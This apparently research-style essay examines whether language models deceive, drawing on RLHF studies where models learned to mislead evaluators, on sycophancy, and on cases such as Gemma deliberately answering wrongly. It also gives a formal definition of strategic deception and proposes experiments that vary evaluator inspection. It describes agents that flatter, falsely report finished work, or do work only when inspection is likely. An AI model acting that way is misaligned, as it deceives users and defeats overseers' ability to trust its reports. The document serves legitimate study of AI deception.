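If half of a model's answers are right (c = 0.5), and evaluators approve 80 per cent of the right answers (a = 0.8) and 40 per cent of the wrong ones (b = 0.4), they approve 60 per cent overall. Raising c to 0.6 by getting more answers right increases approval to 64 per cent. Raising b to 0.5 by making the wrong answers more convincing increases it to 65 per cent. In general, approval rises by a − b per unit increase in c, and by 1 − c per unit increase in b. Making wrong answers more convincing therefore has the greatest advantage over getting more answers right when evaluators are bad at telling right answers from wrong ones and the model is usually wrong.

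Mistakes that evaluators share can reward false answers. If evaluators get one verdict in ten wrong at random, they still approve 90 per cent of true answers and only 10 per cent of false ones. But if they all share the same false belief on one question in ten, a model that always tells the truth gets approval on 90 per cent of questions, while one that repeats whatever the evaluators believe gets it on all of them. Where the evaluators are wrong, the second model keeps a false belief in place instead of creating one.

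*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) warns that a model may learn to lie about its bad behaviour to get a higher reward if an evaluator would disapprove of that behaviour.

However, a trained model may not aim at what its training rewarded. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares this to evolution, which favours animals that spread their genes, although we don't expect animals to think about doing so. A model that gets high ratings might aim for approval. It might also aim to give correct answers but be bad at finding them, or just have a habit of sounding sure.

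### An experiment and its repair

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it better at its task. In their reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Human evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

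The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, small even for 2024. For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests. Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students who could program judged outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the outputs came from before or after RLHF.

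| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' wrong verdicts, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs they approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The last row uses only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase there comes from how convincing the outputs were. Evaluators weren't being lazier either, since on programming they spent slightly longer on outputs from after RLHF (558 seconds on average) than on those from before (540).

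The researchers also trained models with correctness as the reward. Correctness then rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than under the original rewards. In the reading task, evaluators often found these models' arguments unconvincing and said they weren't sure, presumably because the training had not rewarded good arguments.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the code and found that the reading task made it very hard for the model to answer correctly. During training, the model saw only the first part of each passage. They used GPT-4o to check whether that part contained enough information to answer the question, and it answered no for 86 to 88 per cent of examples. The reward model never saw the passage at all. When they reran the original training, the model learned to answer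 with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

In the formula above, c could not move far from 0.5 because there were two answers to guess between, so better arguments were almost the only way left to raise approval.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward. They gave both programs the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and prompted the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model stayed close to chance, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn the task, but switching to the newer model or prompting it to reason stopped its accuracy from falling.

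They didn't repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They also looked briefly at the programming task, where the code had shortened about a third of the problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task.

In a reply published with the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. They say that other companies may also train on shortened texts, and that a reward model that is not given the passage simulates a person who has no time to check it. A reader objected that the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice.

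The experiment seems to show what can happen when a reward model lacks access to what it is judging, and to provide much less evidence about how often that happens. However, the human evaluators had the passage and still approved more wrong answers after RLHF. The model probably wasn't lying to them. For most training examples it had no way of knowing which answer was right, so its arguments were closer to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

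### Flattery without a wish to please

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) studies widely used models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, both before and after RLHF or similar training. It compares five measures of deception, including regret and what it calls belief misalignment, with human ratings on four tasks, and then trains models over several turns of conversation to deceive less. Such measures can show whether a model leaves listeners with worse beliefs, but not whether it was aiming to do so.

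A model might flatter people while trying to be accurate. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, treat a language model as an agent that does what is best according to its picture of the world, but that picture is too simple to be right. For example, it may not distinguish agreement from correctness. The agent acts, fits its picture to the feedback as well as it can, and acts again. A behaviour can persist if the feedback it produces supports beliefs that make the same behaviour look best.

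Suppose an assistant agrees with every user. The users are right 60 per cent of the time, but they approve of its answers 90 per cent of the time. If the assistant mistakes approval for correctness, it concludes that agreeing is correct 90 per cent of the time. It never disagrees, so it never gets the feedback that might correct that estimate. The assistant could be aiming at an outcome, giving correct answers, and still flatter everyone because of a false belief. Its errors would then be honest, like Steffi's about the philosophy talk.

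An assistant that knew the difference and wanted approval would behave the same way. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six model families, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, confirm their predictions, and they take this to rule out explanations that assume the models have an accurate picture of the world. This conclusion seems too strong, because if one combination of beliefs and goals fits the behaviour, others might too.

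### Ascribing beliefs and goals to a chatbot

One response is to take Dennett's intentional stance, as Smith and colleagues do, and ascribe to a system whichever beliefs and goals best predict its behavior. Programmers often do this. If a coding assistant keeps suggesting the wrong commands, a programmer may decide that it "thinks" she is using a different tool. She predicts that correcting this in her instructions will improve the suggestions, and it does, even though she knows nothing about the assistant's internal workings.

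If we know what an agent wants and what it does, we can often work out what it believes. With animals, food and safety are usually good guesses about what they want. With language models, we often know neither the goals nor the beliefs, so many combinations of the two could explain the same behavior. It is also hard to check a chatbot's words against its other actions, because in an ordinary conversation it only produces words.

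Others think beliefs and goals are the wrong explanation, because a model may only be repeating patterns from its training or playing a character. Smith and colleagues also take these possibilities seriously. They adapt Mitchell and Thompson's 1986 framework for animals to distinguish three levels of deception. A stick insect deceives passively, because its body looks like a twig whatever it does. An opossum that plays dead is responding to danger, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. In AI systems, this third level worries them most.

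A learned habit can look just like deliberate deception. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. It may be acting on an idea of what its owner believes, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it whines just as much when its owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a habit. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

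Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is trying to deceive. MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The President asks whether there has been a breach, and the agent has something to hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, replies that everything is secure, and describes the agent's stiff posture and racing pulse between lines of dialogue. MASK counts the answer as dishonest, but it reads like fiction, which can include invented claims without deceiving the reader.

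Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed, when asked, that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompts. The questions may have made the models suspicious, so the answers don't prove that Gemini had doubts while it was playing the secret agent.

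A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it kept saying it was Qwen and was hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about which model it was, its answers were mistakes rather than lies.

A user asked Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question about viruses and said the right answer would help make a biological weapon. Gemma gave a wrong answer, then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan. A person who announced a trick this way would hardly be trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was trying to reconcile its tendency to refuse with an instruction to reply with a single letter, but they allow that it may have wanted to deceive the user and been unable to hide it.

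A model's written reasoning sometimes settles whether it aims at beliefs or at outcomes. If a model writes that it will say something false so that the user will believe it, few people would call the false statement a reflex. The most sophisticated deception that Smith and colleagues knew of in 2025 relied on this kind of written reasoning. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, so an innocent-looking explanation is weak evidence of honesty.

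Looking inside a model may not settle the question either. Smith and colleagues imagine an enormous table that stores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. The table behaves exactly like the model on those questions, but nothing inside it would help predict which answers were deceptive. Real models aren't tables, but they might resemble a chess program that prefers one move after a long search, even though no single part of the program stores the fact that the move is better. Researchers may still find parts of a belief or goal inside a model, and even partial evidence could help them decide between two explanations.

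### Thormann's definition

Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a work in progress from 2026, looks for states that do the job of beliefs and desires but require much less of a system. They need no consciousness, for example, and no mind at all. Thormann calls them g-beliefs and g-desires, where "g" stands for "generalized", and defines them together by two conditions:

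1. A g-belief that p and a g-desire for q together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true.
2. The system could combine the same g-belief with a different g-desire, or the same g-desire with a different g-belief, and would then behave differently.

A thermostat qualifies in a very limited way. If it g-believes the room is at 17 degrees and g-desires 20, it turns the heating on. If either number changes enough, it turns the heating off. A table fails the second condition because it does the same thing whatever happens. An animal alarm call that always triggers the same escape fails it too.

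"Function" has the same historical sense here as in the functional account of deception, and a function can come from training as well as from design or selection. That account had trouble with Ana's fires because the trick was new and so had no history. Thormann's version seems to avoid this problem because it assigns the function to Ana's ability to act on her beliefs and desires, which does have a history.

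An agent E strategically deceives an agent A if and only if:

1. E's behaviour causes A to g-believe something false, p, or prevents A from coming to g-believe that p is false.
2. E g-believes that p is false.
3. E's g-attitudes cause the behaviour in the way they function to do. In particular, (a) E g-desires that A g-believe p, or that A not g-believe that p is false, and (b) E g-believes that the behaviour will make A g-believe p.

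The first condition requires success. The second excludes honest mistakes, and also Michael, who had no opinion about the bridge. The third excludes accidents such as Ana's dropped torch, because her desire to fool Bo wouldn't have caused the fires in the normal way. The definition seems meant to cover the hay that hid the gate, since conditions 1 and 3a allow for preventing a true belief. But 3b, probably by oversight, doesn't mention prevention, so taken literally it excludes the hay if Ana expected Bo never to think about gates.

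Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a bad business plan and the chatbot calls the plan brilliant. If the chatbot has only learned that criticism gets low ratings, it has no g-desire about what the user believes, and condition 3 fails. If training has given it a g-belief that users' ideas are always brilliant, which Thormann thinks is possible, condition 2 fails. But if it g-believes that the plan is bad, wants the user to think otherwise, and chooses its praise because it expects this user to believe the praise, the flattery is strategic deception.

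A hallucination, in the sense of an incidental falsehood, fails condition 3. A chatbot that invents a book title to fill a gap in a reading list needn't g-desire that anyone believe the book exists. In Thormann's example, a chatbot says there is a seahorse emoji, which it learned from internet forums, and backs up its answer with a link. It may well g-desire that the user believe this, but it fails condition 2 because it g-believes what it says.

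False reports of finished work are harder to classify. Suppose a coding agent tells a user that all the tests passed, though it never ran them, and the user believes it. The agent may have lost track of what it did, it may end every task with the same report of success, or it may expect the report to satisfy the user so that they stop asking.

| Case (the listener believes the claim each time) | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Strategic deception |
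|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery from habit | Depends | No | No |
| Flattery the chatbot g-believes | No | Depends | No |
| Flattery it chooses to mislead this user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented book title | Depends | No | No |
| Seahorse emoji | No | Depends | No |
| False report by an agent that lost track | No | Depends | No |
| False report from habit | Yes | No | No |
| False report the agent makes in order to be believed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

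All three false reports mislead the user equally. Thormann argues that the distinction still matters, because a system with the right g-attitudes can adjust its behaviour to what each listener knows and is likely to believe. Smith and colleagues make a related point about sycophancy. Developers can measure and reduce it without knowing whether the model intends it, but that may not work against a system that is trying to mislead the people measuring it.

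We could tell the cases apart by looking for the g-attitudes inside the model. Researchers often use a probe, a small program they train to read information from a model's internal activity, such as whether the model is processing a true or false statement. Thormann describes experiments in which Yang and colleagues told models to lie, then replaced some of the models' internal activity with activity from honest answers. The models then answered honestly. Zhu and colleagues found that a probe could also read what a character in a story believed.

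These pieces are promising, but nobody has yet shown that they work together as the definition requires. Thormann proposes probing a model at the end of a deceptive answer for a representation of the listener acquiring a false belief, and then interfering with that representation. If the model became worse at deceiving, this would be evidence for condition 3b. Wen and colleagues found that a probing method did little better than chance on their programming model, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code on cue. One possible reason is that their model didn't represent its programs as wrong, in which case a probe for dishonesty would have had nothing to detect.

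Even a perfect test for Thormann's conditions would not show whether an agent aims at a belief or at an outcome. Ana meets condition 3a whether she wants Bo to hold the belief for its own sake or only wants him to leave.

### Changing what the evaluator can see

A better way to distinguish aiming at beliefs from aiming at outcomes is to keep the task fixed and vary what the evaluator can observe. Suppose an agent gains 10 units of utility from reaching its goal, loses 5 by finishing the task, and loses 1 by falsely reporting that the task is finished. The evaluator always reads the report and, with probability v, also inspects the work, which exposes any false report.

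If the agent's goal is for the evaluator to believe that the work is done, finishing the work yields 5 and a false report yields 10(1 − v) − 1, where v is the chance of an inspection. The agent should then finish the work only if v is above 0.4. If its goal is for the work to be done, finishing it yields 5 and a false report yields −1, whatever v is. So experimenters can vary the chance of an inspection that they tell the agent and see whether it finishes the work less often when that chance is low.

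They can also change what the evaluator already believes. This is close to the earlier test for intention, which checked whether the agent still acted when an effect was guaranteed.

| Situation | Agent with the belief goal | Agent with the outcome goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work undone, evaluator will inspect it | Does the work | Does the work |
| Work undone, evaluator will see only a report | Reports that it is done | Does the work |
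| Work undone, evaluator already believes it is done | Stops | Does the work |
| Work done, evaluator believes it isn't | Corrects the evaluator | Stops |

Both goals lead to the same behaviour in the first row, so good behaviour under full inspection reveals little about which goal an agent has. An agent with both goals would do the work and correct the evaluator.

A habit could produce some of the same results. An agent trained to work carefully whenever someone mentions an inspection will seem to have a belief goal even if it has no idea what inspectors believe. Experimenters could test for this by mentioning an inspection of someone else's work, which should not affect an agent that cares about what the evaluator will believe about its own work. They could also make the evaluator more sceptical, as with the dog's owner, and see whether the agent adapts its report.

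The agent may also misread the change. If experimenters say that nobody will look at its work, it may conclude that the work doesn't matter or that the situation is fictional. It would be better to let the agent learn from ordinary details of a realistic task what the evaluator can see. Agents that edit files or run programs are particularly useful for these experiments because, unlike a chatbot in conversation, they leave a record of actions to compare with their reports.

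An agent that seems to care about the evaluator's belief might want that belief only as a means to a high score. The score is a fact about the world, so the agent would have an outcome goal that happens to depend on a belief, as Ana's did. To check for this, experimenters could tell the agent that an automatic test of the work will decide the score and that the evaluator will only read the report. An agent that wants the score should then do the work, while one that wants the evaluator's good opinion has no new reason to.

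Wen and colleagues compared rewards for approval with rewards for correctness during training, so their results show what each reward produces, not what a trained model aims at. Chandna and colleagues came closer to the test above by giving the reward model the full passage, but they gave it to the language model too. Neither study varied the information a trained model had about its evaluator.

Any such experiment also depends on the agent believing what it learns about the evaluator. An agent with a belief goal will still do any unfinished work if it suspects that someone will inspect it. Finished work is therefore evidence of an outcome goal only if there is separate evidence that the agent thought nobody would look.
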